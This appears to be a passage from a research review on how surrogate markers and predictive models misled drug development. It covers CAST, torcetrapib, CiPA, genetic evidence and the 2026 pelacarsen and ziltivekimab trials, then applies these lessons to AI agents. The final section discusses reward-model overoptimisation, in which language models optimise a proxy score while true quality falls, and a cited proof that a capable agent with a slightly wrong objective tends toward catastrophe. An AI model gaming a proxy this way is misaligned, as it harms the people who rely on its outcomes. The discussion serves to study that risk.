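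But the theory cannot establish whether a better marker means a better outcome for a drug whose outcomes nobody has recorded. Liu and colleagues assume that similar patients respond in the same way in the old trial and the new population, which is reasonable when doctors extend a drug to new patients but not when they switch to a different drug. The resilience methods centre their simulations on the curves from earlier treatments. Trials of several statins could show how much those curves vary between statins, but a statistician who used them to assess torcetrapib would still have had to guess how much to allow for its effect on aldosterone.

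## Computer and genetic models: could they have foreseen the harm?

Computer simulations and genetic studies are meant to predict a new drug's effects before many patients take it. Several models now reproduce the dangers of flecainide and torcetrapib, but researchers built these models after the trial results came out.

Researchers who already know that a drug raises mortality can use that knowledge to choose which tissue to simulate and which side effects to look for, and they may stop adjusting a model once it gives the right answer. The model may still be correct, and may explain how the drug does harm. But learning how often a model is wrong requires recording its forecasts before the results exist. A weaker check is to test it on existing results that its builders did not use to tune it.

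### Simulating flecainide

In 1991, two years after the first results of the rhythm-drug trial CAST, Frank Starmer and his colleagues simulated sodium-channel block in a line of heart cells. They triggered a normal beat and then an extra one at varying intervals after it. A very early extra beat dies out because the cells around it have not recovered, and a late one spreads in both directions and is harmless. An extra beat that falls between these times, in a short "vulnerable period", spreads in one direction only, which is how re-entry begins. Blocking sodium channels lengthened this period. The simulation covered sodium-channel block in general and did not model the doses of flecainide or encainide that patients took.

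In 2011, Jonathan Moreno, Colleen Clancy and their colleagues built a more realistic model of how flecainide and lidocaine affect the heart. They modelled how the drugs bind to sodium channels, then put the drugged channels into simulated cells, tissue and a whole heart whose shape came from a scan. They used concentrations found in the blood of treated patients, about 0.5 to 2 micromoles per litre for flecainide and 5 to 20 for lidocaine. According to the review *Computational Cardiology*, the two drugs blocked the sodium current in much the same way, and simulating a single cell could not explain why flecainide is more dangerous. The difference appeared only in larger pieces of simulated tissue, where the vulnerable period was longer with flecainide. Experiments on rabbit hearts agreed with the model.

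This is a good explanation, and the rabbits provided a partly independent check. But CAST had reported 22 years earlier, so flecainide was already known to be dangerous and was an obvious choice. Lidocaine was the safer comparison, but its effect on deaths after heart attacks is unresolved, so part of the answer the model matched is uncertain.

The same review describes a simulation of dog heart tissue in which d-sotalol lengthened the vulnerable period and another rhythm drug, amiodarone, shortened it. That fits the additional deaths on d-sotalol in the SWORD trial, but this simulation also came after the trial's results.

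Later simulations explain the CAST deaths in different ways. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* starts from the observation that sodium channels change position within cells at the edge of an old scar. *Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia* simulates a new shortage of blood and finds that the difference in thickness between the heart's two ventricles matters. Both explanations could be right. The deaths don't distinguish between them, because both models produce more dangerous rhythms when sodium current falls. The first paper also notes that researchers still dispute whether the drugs killed by disturbing the heart's rhythm or by weakening its contraction, which a purely electrical model cannot settle.

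These models are also hard to check in detail. *Rate-dependent effects of lidocaine on cardiac dynamics* reports that some models of how a drug acts on the sodium channel have up to 26 variables, and that it remains unclear why some sodium-channel blockers prevent arrhythmias and others provoke them.

A simulation like Starmer's could have given doctors a reason to worry in the early 1980s, if anyone had run it. It could not have shown whether the drugs would kill one patient in 20 or one in 2,000, because that depends on how often patients have an extra beat at the wrong moment, so doctors would still have needed the trial. The models may prove more useful for choosing a drug for one patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests using them to help rank sodium-channel blockers, but only after doctors have excluded the drugs that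 are unsafe for that patient according to guidelines. This order seems right, since the guidelines rest partly on CAST.

### CiPA: a model that regulators helped to build

The best-tested heart simulation comes from the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a project that the FDA and its partners began in 2013. The project focuses on torsades de pointes, a dangerous rhythm that can occur when a drug makes heart cells take too long to recover. Under international guidelines dating from 2005, companies are expected to check whether a new drug blocks a particular potassium channel and whether it delays recovery on an electrocardiogram. These checks catch most dangerous drugs but also flag safe ones. Verapamil, for example, blocks the potassium channel but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel.

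CiPA therefore combines a drug's effects on several channels:

1. Laboratories measure how strongly the drug blocks each channel at different concentrations.
2. A computer model of a human heart cell uses these measurements to simulate a beat, at one to four times the highest concentration expected in patients.
3. The model adds up the electric charge that six currents carry across the cell membrane during the beat. A low total means that the cell is closer to misfiring.
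4. Thresholds for this total sort drugs into low, intermediate and high risk.

The researchers set the thresholds with 12 drugs, froze the model and then tested it on 16 others. In 2019 they reported that it had met every performance target they had set in advance. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation of one notorious drug. But experts had already ranked the 16 drugs by their record in patients, so the test shows that the model can reproduce known risks it was not tuned on. It could do worse on new drugs, particularly if they act on channels that it leaves out.

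Regulators now accept such models as supporting evidence. International guidance adopted in 2022 explains how companies should validate a model and how its results can be weighed alongside laboratory and clinical data. The guidance does not require companies to use CiPA's model, and a good score does not by itself exempt a drug from study in patients.

CiPA would probably not have caught the danger of flecainide in CAST. It simulates a single cell, so it cannot reproduce re-entry, which needs a wave moving through tissue. It is also designed to predict a different rhythm, torsades. Its low-risk group includes mexiletine, a class I drug. That may be correct for torsades, but class I drugs as a group raised the odds of death in pooled trials after heart attacks.

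### Looking for torcetrapib's other targets

In 2010 Roger Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, asked why torcetrapib raises blood pressure. They compared the part of CETP the drug binds to with the binding sites of other human proteins, and listed proteins the drug might also block. They then built a computer model of the kidney as a network of chemical reactions and removed the reactions that depended on those proteins. Some of the proteins that mattered in the model were already known to affect kidney function in people born without them.

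The method is ingenious, but Pfizer had stopped its torcetrapib trial more than three years earlier. Chang's team modelled the kidney because they knew they were looking for a cause of high blood pressure. Somebody testing a new drug would not know whether to look in the kidney, the liver or the immune system. The model also left out the adrenal gland, the source of the extra aldosterone.

A study of one drug cannot show how many false alarms the method would raise, but they could easily outnumber the true ones. Most drugs bind to several proteins besides the intended one, usually without causing deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 drugs are ready for large trials and 10 of them would raise mortality. A method that flags 8 of those 10 and 30 per cent of the rest would flag 65 drugs, of which 57 are safe. A company could not abandon every drug on such a list, but it could use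 the list to decide what to measure in early trials. In torcetrapib's case, however, blood pressure measurements had already revealed the problem.

### Genes as a natural trial

Genetic studies start from people instead of proteins. For each gene, a child receives one of the mother's two copies and one of the father's two, and chance decides which. Some variants raise or lower a marker such as cholesterol for life. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers use these variants roughly as a trial uses random assignment, and compare rates of disease in people who did and did not inherit them:

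effect of the marker on disease = effect of the variant on disease ÷ effect of the variant on the marker

For example, if a genetic variant raises a marker by 10 units and the risk of a heart attack by 6 per cent, each unit adds about 0.6 per cent to the risk. The calculation is valid only if the variant really changes the marker, is no more common in people who are at risk for other reasons, and affects the disease only through the marker. Researchers can check the first condition, but the last is the hardest to establish because many genes have more than one effect.

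The method's best-known success concerns HDL cholesterol. In 2012 Benjamin Voight, Sekar Kathiresan and their colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL by about 5 milligrams per decilitre without much effect on other blood fats. They expected carriers to have 13 per cent fewer heart attacks, based on ordinary observational studies, but carriers had almost exactly as many as other people (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). The team did find a strong link between heart attacks and variants that affect LDL cholesterol.

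The HDL study appeared over five years after torcetrapib failed and in the same month that the dalcetrapib trial stopped. But it came before the results of the large niacin trial, which it forecast correctly. The genetic evidence on PCSK9, a protein that keeps LDL in the blood, was earlier and more useful. In 2006 researchers reported that people born with a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene had low LDL and much less heart disease, and drugs that block the protein later reduced heart attacks.

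Even perfect genetic evidence would not have revealed that torcetrapib was dangerous. In 2010 Reecha Sofat, Aroon Hingorani and their colleagues found that people with less active CETP genes had higher HDL but no higher blood pressure. Before the trial, that finding would have been reassuring. But torcetrapib raised blood pressure through its effects on proteins other than CETP, and variants in the CETP gene don't reproduce those effects.

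### Two genetic targets that failed in 2026

Genetic studies also pointed to lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, and interleukin-6, a protein that drives inflammation. In November 2026 investigators published large trials of a drug against each. Cardiologists had been confident about lipoprotein(a), and one recalls in Schwitzer (2026), *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, that a good result was "uniformly expected". The figures below come from two reports by the same journalist, Campbell (2026), *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*, and Campbell (2026), *ZEUS*. In cells with two percentages, the one for the drug comes first.

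| | Pelacarsen | Ziltivekimab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,322 with cardiovascular disease and high lipoprotein(a) | 6,376 with cardiovascular disease, kidney disease and signs of inflammation |
| Median follow-up | 4.7 years | 33 months |
| Marker, compared with placebo | Lipoprotein(a) down 78 points | Free interleukin-6 down 76 points |
| Main outcome | 12.3% and 12.1% | 17.6% and 17.7% |
| Hazard ratio | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) |
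| Deaths from any cause | 5.7% and 5.9% | 16.9% and 17.0% |
| Hazard ratio | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.12) |

The main outcome was cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, and in the pelacarsen trial it also included an urgent operation to reopen an artery. Neither drug raised total mortality, but both had side effects. Nineteen patients on pelacarsen had a severe allergic reaction, compared with none on placebo. Ziltivekimab caused about one additional serious infection for every 40 patients, and 1.6 per cent of patients taking it had a serious blood clot in a vein, compared with 0.6 per cent on placebo.

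#### Was it too late to lower lipoprotein(a)?

Campbell reports that the pelacarsen investigators suggested that a few years of lower lipoprotein(a) may not bring the benefit of lifelong low levels. People with a protective variant have had less of it since birth, while the average patient in the trial was nearly 60 and already had diseased arteries.

This is plausible, but researchers had tried to allow for it. In 2018 Stephen Burgess and his colleagues calculated how far a drug would have to lower lipoprotein(a) to match the benefit of a standard reduction in LDL, which cuts coronary disease by about 22 per cent within a few years. They assumed that lifelong exposure exaggerates the benefit equally for both particles, and arrived at about 100 milligrams per decilitre. Pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by roughly 70, which by that estimate should have prevented about 16 per cent of coronary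 events. The trial's result is compatible with a reduction of at most 10 per cent.

Patients stopping treatment early could explain some of the shortfall. In the pelacarsen group, 35 per cent stopped their injections early, compared with 18 per cent on placebo. If the pelacarsen patients who stopped had got no benefit at all, the expected reduction would fall from 16 to about 10 per cent, which is at the edge of what the trial's results allow. That assumption is pessimistic, because many of them must have taken the drug for years before stopping.

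A higher dose seems unlikely to have produced a benefit. Patients who began with the highest levels of lipoprotein(a) had the most to gain, yet among those with at least 90 milligrams per decilitre the hazard ratio was 1.00. Newer drugs remove over 90 per cent of lipoprotein(a), but pelacarsen had already lowered the typical patient's level to one that doctors do not consider high. The investigators also note that most patients were taking strong statins. Fewer heart attacks would make a benefit harder to detect, but about 500 patients in each group still had an event.

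The genetic evidence may itself be misleading. The variants that raise lipoprotein(a) mostly do so by shortening its main protein, so carriers have particles that are different as well as more numerous. If the particles' shape causes some of the damage, a drug that only reduces their number would help less than the genetic evidence suggests. The trial cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the damage is done earlier in life. Trials of three stronger drugs are still running, so researchers can record forecasts before the results are known.

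Steven Nissen, the trial's senior author, still considers lipoprotein(a) an important cause of disease, and the American Heart Association reports that the researchers want everyone tested for it. Even if lowering it does nothing, testing may identify people with high levels who would benefit from other treatment.

#### The wrong patients or the wrong molecule?

The case for blocking interleukin-6 rested partly on CANTOS, an earlier trial in which the drug canakinumab reduced cardiovascular events by about 15 per cent. Canakinumab blocks a different protein, which acts earlier in the chain of inflammation. According to NephJC's *ZEUS* (2026), a later analysis of CANTOS linked the benefit to how much each patient's interleukin-6 had changed. This link is weak evidence because patients who respond strongly to a drug may be healthier to begin with, like the dialysis patients who reached a high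 haemoglobin.

The genetic evidence was also less direct than it looked. Campbell notes that it points most consistently to the gene for the interleukin-6 receptor, whereas ziltivekimab binds interleukin-6 itself. People with the best-studied receptor variant have more interleukin-6 in their blood, but their cells respond to it less. A drug that blocks the receptor would mimic the variant more closely, though it could also cause infections.

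Paul Ridker, who led both CANTOS and the ziltivekimab trial, says the second trial may have tested the wrong patients. They were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and more often had diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure, so lowering inflammation might have come too late for them. But the investigators chose these patients because they expected them to benefit, so this explanation needs to be tested in its own trial. Trials in other patients have not yet settled the question. According to 虎嗅网's *IL-6抑制剂ziltivekimab三项III期临床失败，心血管抗炎赛道遭遇重估* (2026) ("Three phase 3 trials of the IL-6 inhibitor ziltivekimab fail"), the manufacturer ended two heart failure trials early in September because success looked unlikely. Campbell still listed one of them as running in November.

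### Can AI forecast a trial?

In August 2026 Perlman and colleagues published a forecast for VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the PCSK9 drug evolocumab. They had trained a machine-learning model on patients' records and a database of what drugs do, and used it to simulate both arms of the trial. They had locked the model before the trial's results became public. According to Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026), the model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 (0.70 to 0.87) for major cardiovascular events, and the trial's result was 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86).

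That is the right design, but the forecast was published nine months after the trial's results, so readers have to take the researchers' word that the forecast came first. The trial was also easy to forecast, because a large trial of the same drug in 2017 had found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for much the same outcome. Repeating that number would have been nearly as close. A trial of pelacarsen would have been a far harder test.

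The team also simulated 22 earlier trials. The model correctly predicted 89 per cent of the successes, but about one in five of the trials it predicted would succeed did not. According to Yesil Science, the model cannot predict side effects that have no precedent in its data. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone was one such side effect, so a similar model might have predicted that the drug's trial would succeed.

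Mayo Clinic researchers used the records of nearly 60,000 patients with heart failure to simulate 226 completed trials of 17 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure* reports that the virtual trials were right about all 17 drugs, seven of which had shown a benefit. The results were already known, so this does not establish how well the method would work on a new drug. Nansu Zong, who led the work, told the Mayo Clinic's news service that the model can predict whether a drug will be beneficial but not by how much. Doctors also need to know whether a drug that fails is useless or lethal, and a forecast of "no benefit" does not distinguish between the two.

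### What the heart trials imply for AI drug discovery

In a passage that Schwitzer quotes, the medical news site STAT responded to the pelacarsen and ziltivekimab trials by advising readers to remember heart disease the next time someone promises that AI will cure every disease. STAT argued that new technologies have repeatedly failed to speed up drug development, and that genetics was supposed to improve the odds of success but "did anything but".

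The warning about AI is reasonable, but the verdict on genetics is too harsh, because two failures are weak evidence of how genetically supported drugs do on average. In 2024 Eric Minikel, Matthew Nelson and their colleagues compared thousands of drug programmes and found that those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from first human trials to approval. AI might improve the odds in a similar way, though most drugs would still fail, some of them unexpectedly.

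Vas Narasimhan, who runs pelacarsen's manufacturer, Novartis, and sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic, is also cautious. In an article by קאהאן (2026), *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* ("Drug giant's chief cools the enthusiasm"), he says that AI will not cure cancer within a decade and that people understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the body. Nobody can measure that percentage, but gaps in knowledge matter particularly for harm, because a model trained on what is known is least useful for predicting a side effect nobody has seen. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, also ask for results rather than rhetoric.

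A phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, began in September 2026. In this disease, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Phase 3 trials in this disease usually use the same measurement, called forced vital capacity, as their main outcome. It is a reasonable choice because patients whose capacity falls quickly tend to die sooner, but it is still a surrogate marker.

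Doctors used to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis with a steroid, the immune suppressant azathioprine and the antioxidant N-acetylcysteine, partly because they believed that inflammation caused the lung scarring. In a trial published in 2012, 8 of 77 patients on the combination died, compared with 1 of 78 on placebo. Forced vital capacity, a measure of lung function, fell by about the same amount in both groups, so it did not reveal the harm.

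## Evidence on AI agents that act on confident internal models

The doctors who gave that combination for scarred lungs could not tell from their theory of the disease, or from the measurement they followed, that patients were dying. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, could make the same kind of mistake without being deceptive or having bad aims. It uses a model learned from data to predict what an action will do, checks a proxy it can measure, and acts. The proxy may improve while the outcome people care about gets worse. This can happen because the action has effects the model leaves out, or because the proxy stopped tracking the outcome once somebody acted on it.

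The most relevant experiments concern programs that learned from hospital records, and language models trained to please an imperfect judge.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s American researchers trained several computer models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. When Rich Caruana and his colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, they explained that hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

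The prediction was accurate only while asthmatic patients received the care that kept them alive, and a hospital that sent them home because of it would have removed that care. The researchers caught the error because this model's rules were written in words and doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might have missed a similar error about a less familiar condition. Their most accurate model, a neural network, had learned from the same records, but nobody could read what it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

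### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they don't know the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the actions that earn the most reward. They trained the program on the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Every four hours, it sorted each patient into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses to maximize expected survival at 90 days.

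The researchers tested the AI Clinician only on records of patients whom doctors had already treated. They estimated that the value of its treatment choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' choices. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that they rewarded the program for survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can reduce survival. This was a sensible choice because it avoided training the program on a surrogate marker. But its designers judged the program by estimated survival, which is also a proxy for actual survival.

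Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how unreliable such estimates can be. Three of the AI Clinician's designers took part. They built a similar program from the same database and evaluated it by importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight:

w = product over all decisions of π<sub>e</sub>(a | s) ÷ π<sub>b</sub>(a | s)

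Here π<sub>e</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the program would choose action a for a patient in state s, and π<sub>b</sub>(a | s) is the probability that doctors would. If the program recommends exactly one dose for each state, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor chooses a different one. A typical patient in these records had 13 decisions. If the doctor and the program agreed half the time, their choices would match throughout for only about one such patient in 8,000.

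In the actual test, an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients counted, and they had unusually short stays. About five of 25 patients would die at the overall death rate of 21 per cent, compared with about four at 15 per cent, so there were too few patients to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

The same paper reports other warning signs:

- The program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated such patients aggressively, and many died anyway, so the records contained little to show that withholding treatment would be worse.
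- By one estimate, never treating anyone was the best policy of all. Only patients who had needed neither fluid nor vasopressors counted towards that estimate, and they were at low risk.
- The model's own forecast gave the program a value of about 70. A policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50, unless patients also left intensive care much sooner.
- Patients whose doses matched the program's were less likely to die, but the graph looked much the same for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so they end up far from almost any recommendation.

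The last point weakens one of the main arguments for the AI Clinician, which relied on the same kind of comparison. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) dropped this kind of statistical evaluation, partly because a policy of withholding treatment can score so well on it.

In their 2019 reply to other critics, Komorowski and colleagues said that they had barred the program from choosing very rare treatments. They also noted that it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than doctors gave, so a bias towards untreated patients could not explain its high score. This is a fair answer about that bias, but in 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action no more than 5 per cent of the time. They also reported that when the model simulated the doctors' decisions, it predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, close to the actual rate of 22.5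 per cent. This shows that the model could reproduce what had happened under the doctors' treatment, as the pneumonia model could, but it does not show what would happen under different treatment.

### Has anyone tested such a program on patients?

A larger successor study has the same basic weakness. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide when to add vasopressin, using records from 14,453 patients in all. It recommended the drug for 87 per cent of patients in the outside hospitals, where doctors had given it to 31 per cent. The odds of death were lower when treatment matched the program's rule (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

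The researchers adjusted for many differences between patients, but their result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward equal weight. The reward combined deaths with blood pressure and other surrogate markers, which the AI Clinician's designers had deliberately avoided. The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*, adds that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues rightly call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

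Evidence from patients remains scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, from September, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. The AI Clinician has therefore not been shown to help or harm patients.

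### Why planning finds a model's mistakes

A planner compares the predicted results of many actions and takes the one with the best prediction. Every prediction contains some error, and the planner is more likely to choose an action if the model overestimates its result. Suppose 100 treatments are equally good and the model's errors in predicting survival are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the predicted survival for the chosen treatment will be about 12.5 points too high.

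Rare actions cause the most trouble, because the model has least data about them. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites an explanation for dangerous advice in sepsis: for severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates. An invented example shows the effect:

| | Common treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients in the records | 1,000 | 4 |
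| Survived | 700 (70%) | 4 (100%) |
| Lower end of 95% confidence interval | 67% | 40% |

An ordinary planner picks the rare treatment, while a pessimistic planner picks the common one because it ranks treatments by the lower end of the interval. Designers can get a similar effect by forbidding actions that doctors seldom took, as the AI Clinician's designers did.

A pessimistic planner passes over the rare treatment even if it really saves 95 per cent of patients, and so never collects the data that would change the ranking. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that in other fields more training on live results would correct a program's errors, but that researchers cannot train this way on patients. Gottesman and colleagues accept this drawback because nobody can evaluate a treatment that nobody has tried. But a strict rule of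 this kind would have kept doctors from giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions also does little to prevent harmful familiar ones. Many of the treatments that raised mortality were in wide use, so a program trained on records from the time would have had plenty of data about them. The confidence interval in the table accounts only for chance, not for bias in the data. Because of such bias, the pooled studies of hormone therapy showed a benefit that trials could not confirm, and the interval around it was very narrow. A planner that subtracts a penalty for small numbers would have barely reduced that estimate.

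### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Developers often train language models to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers to score well with the proxies.

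At first both scores rose. With further optimisation the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gain in the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. So whatever the constants, training until d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak erases the whole gain. Treating anaemia in kidney disease was somewhat similar, since partial correction helped patients but full correction caused strokes.

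Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences and found that the same formula also fit those results.

More comparison data raises the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the true gain and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large gold model. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If we ignore the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. Optimising beyond what the data support risks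 making the answers worse.

In 2025 Audrey Huang and her colleagues showed that picking the highest-scoring answer eventually backfires as the number of candidates grows, and they proposed a pessimistic selection method that avoids this. Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust an answer when their scores disagree. Jacob Eisenstein and his colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models sometimes share the same mistakes.

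In all these experiments, the "true" score came from another model and the only damage was a lower score. They show that optimising a proxy can lower the score it was meant to raise, but not that anyone comes to harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system pursuing a fixed but slightly wrong objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Whether real agents meet the conditions of the proof is an open question.

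### Do language models know when the evidence is weak?

A system is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. A well-calibrated agent could hold back when its evidence was poor. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, cites earlier work showing that language models' stated certainty is weakly calibrated, and tests whether the models can grade medical evidence.

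In the study, 22 openly available models rated the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A simple statistical classifier using the models' internal activity reached 47 per cent on the same claims, though it seemed to rely largely on their wording.

The test was partly unfair to the models. About 96 per cent of the graded claims came from single trials, which the study graded by ranking them against one another for quality. A one-sentence claim, which is all the models received, gives little indication of that rank. The corpus also included 395 medical reversals, nearly all graded "high" because the evidence had seemed strong before the reversal. A model that answered "very low" because of the reversal would have been marked wrong. The result is a good reason not to rely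 on these models' stated grades, but it doesn't measure how often they are overconfident. The study also did not test the strongest commercial models.

Other researchers have tested whether models repeat outdated advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found that all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 4,290 scenarios with outdated or conflicting guidelines and found that the models also had difficulty.

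Newer models do better when they can read the current guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the new evidence for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 per cent of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9 per cent. Many of the incomplete answers omitted only a detail, so this gap overstates the danger. It is more worrying that 8.4 per cent of the model's recommendations were clinically incorrect even though it had been given the correct guidance. Another model graded the answers. Two clinicians also checked 300 answers from a smaller model and found a gap of 40 percentage points between recognition and full incorporation. The grading model found a gap of 32 points across all of the smaller model's answers, but the 300 were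 not a representative sample.

None of these studies reports how often a model recommends a treatment known to raise mortality. Even a model that never did so might still recommend a harmful drug that nobody has properly tested. That problem is harder because a model can learn from published trials that encainide killed patients, but an untested drug has no such trials.

### How far the analogy holds

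The asthma rule and the reward models support the central part of the analogy. In both, a proxy agreed with the outcome until somebody acted on it, and nobody intended harm. This is related to the surrogate paradox, although the reward models were imperfect measures from the start. There is less evidence for harm through unmodelled paths. Torcetrapib shows how such harm occurs in medicine, and an agent's actions also seem likely to have effects outside its model, but that is an inference from the medical cases.

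AI models that do well on tests can also do poorly in use. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes models that did well on medical benchmarks but poorly with real people, who often did not know what information to provide. *Position* (2026) criticizes most evaluations of medical AI for measuring intermediate tasks rather than the results of treatment.

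*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions a kidney-injury alert that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in use. In the best-known trial of such an alert (Perry Wilson and colleagues, 2021), the alert made no difference overall, but at two non-teaching hospitals 15.6 per cent of patients died with it and 8.6 per cent without it. That alert followed a simple rule, so the trial provides little evidence about learned models, but it does show that detecting a problem accurately need not help the patient.

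Human supervision may catch the crudest errors. Festor and colleagues gave treatment advice, supposedly from an AI system, to 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent including those they asked a senior colleague about. But the researchers had written the unsafe advice, and it consisted of extreme doses. If a program had recommended fluid boluses or rhythm drugs, a doctor who shared its theory would probably have approved them, because they looked like good medicine.

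There is also good reason to think the analogy exaggerates the danger. The treatments that raised mortality did harm through doctors' actions, whereas current medical models seem to fail more often by leaving something out. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that omissions accounted for 76.6 per cent of severely harmful mistakes. That share may change as agents take more actions themselves.

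Many of an agent's actions are also easy to test or undo. A programmer can run new code in isolation and restore the old version if it fails, but a death from arrhythmia is irreversible. An agent may also gather evidence faster than a doctor. It takes about 650 patients to tell a death rate of 8 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and one doctor would need decades to see that many. An agent that handled 1,000 similar cases a day could detect the same difference in failure rates within a day, provided it assigned the action at random and somebody promptly recorded the real outcomes.

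That last condition is often the difficult one. Ninety-day survival takes 90 days to measure, however fast the computer is.

Agents may also propose actions faster than people can test them. That would probably increase the pressure to accept a good explanation or an improved marker instead of a test result, as doctors did with rhythm drugs. The medical cases are therefore probably a much better guide to an agent whose mistakes are permanent and take months to appear than to one that fixes software under good tests.
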